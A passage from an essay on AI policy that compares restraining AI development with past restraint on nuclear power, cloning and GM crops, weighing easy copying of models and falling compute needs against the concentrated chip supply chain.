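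AI may also require more restraint than earlier technologies did. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so halving the number of plants reduces the danger. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough. Partial restraint may also have no effect on a forecast of when such a system first arrives. Just as GM crops still existed after a 99% cut in planting, the arrival date could stay the same after a 99% cut in the number of AI projects if the leading project continued.

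Software is also easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Once someone has released an AI model, governments may be unable to withdraw it the way they could ground Concorde.

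Restraint on AI also becomes harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run needs a thousand times as many chips as a developer could hide, the developer could hide enough after a little over six years at the slow end of that range, or about 20 months at the fast end. American reactors, by contrast, became more expensive while restraint lasted, which helped sustain it. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause because money and talent would go elsewhere. Barnett doesn't rely on this and would also restrict research, a restriction that is harder to verify than a limit on chips.

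### What makes AI easier to restrain

The supply chain for AI chips is much easier to control than the inputs to cloning or farming. A small number of factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a handful of suppliers, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on this concentration, and would also ban research into ways of making chips that inspectors couldn't track. Cloning has no similar bottleneck, because a clinic could work in secret with ordinary laboratory equipment.

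Chips also give governments some control over developers who move abroad, since a company can relocate its staff much more easily than it can build a new supply of advanced chips. Heninger thinks ordinary institutions could therefore regulate AI without the global police state that some critics of a long pause predict. His argument is more convincing for a ten-year pause than for a hundred-year one, because over a century other countries could build their own chip factories and researchers could find ways to develop advanced AI on old chips.

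This advantage may not last. Barnett warns that smuggling and sales to small buyers are spreading chips more widely, and that new methods let developers train a model across many separate sites. He also expects society to become more dependent on AI, which would make restraint less popular. He acknowledges that nobody knows where the point of no return is. The trends he describes all make the speed *v* depend on the start date *S*. A modeller who draws the two independently will give a ban that begins in 2035 the same strength as one that begins in 2028, even though enforcing the later ban could require finding many more, and much smaller, groups of chips.
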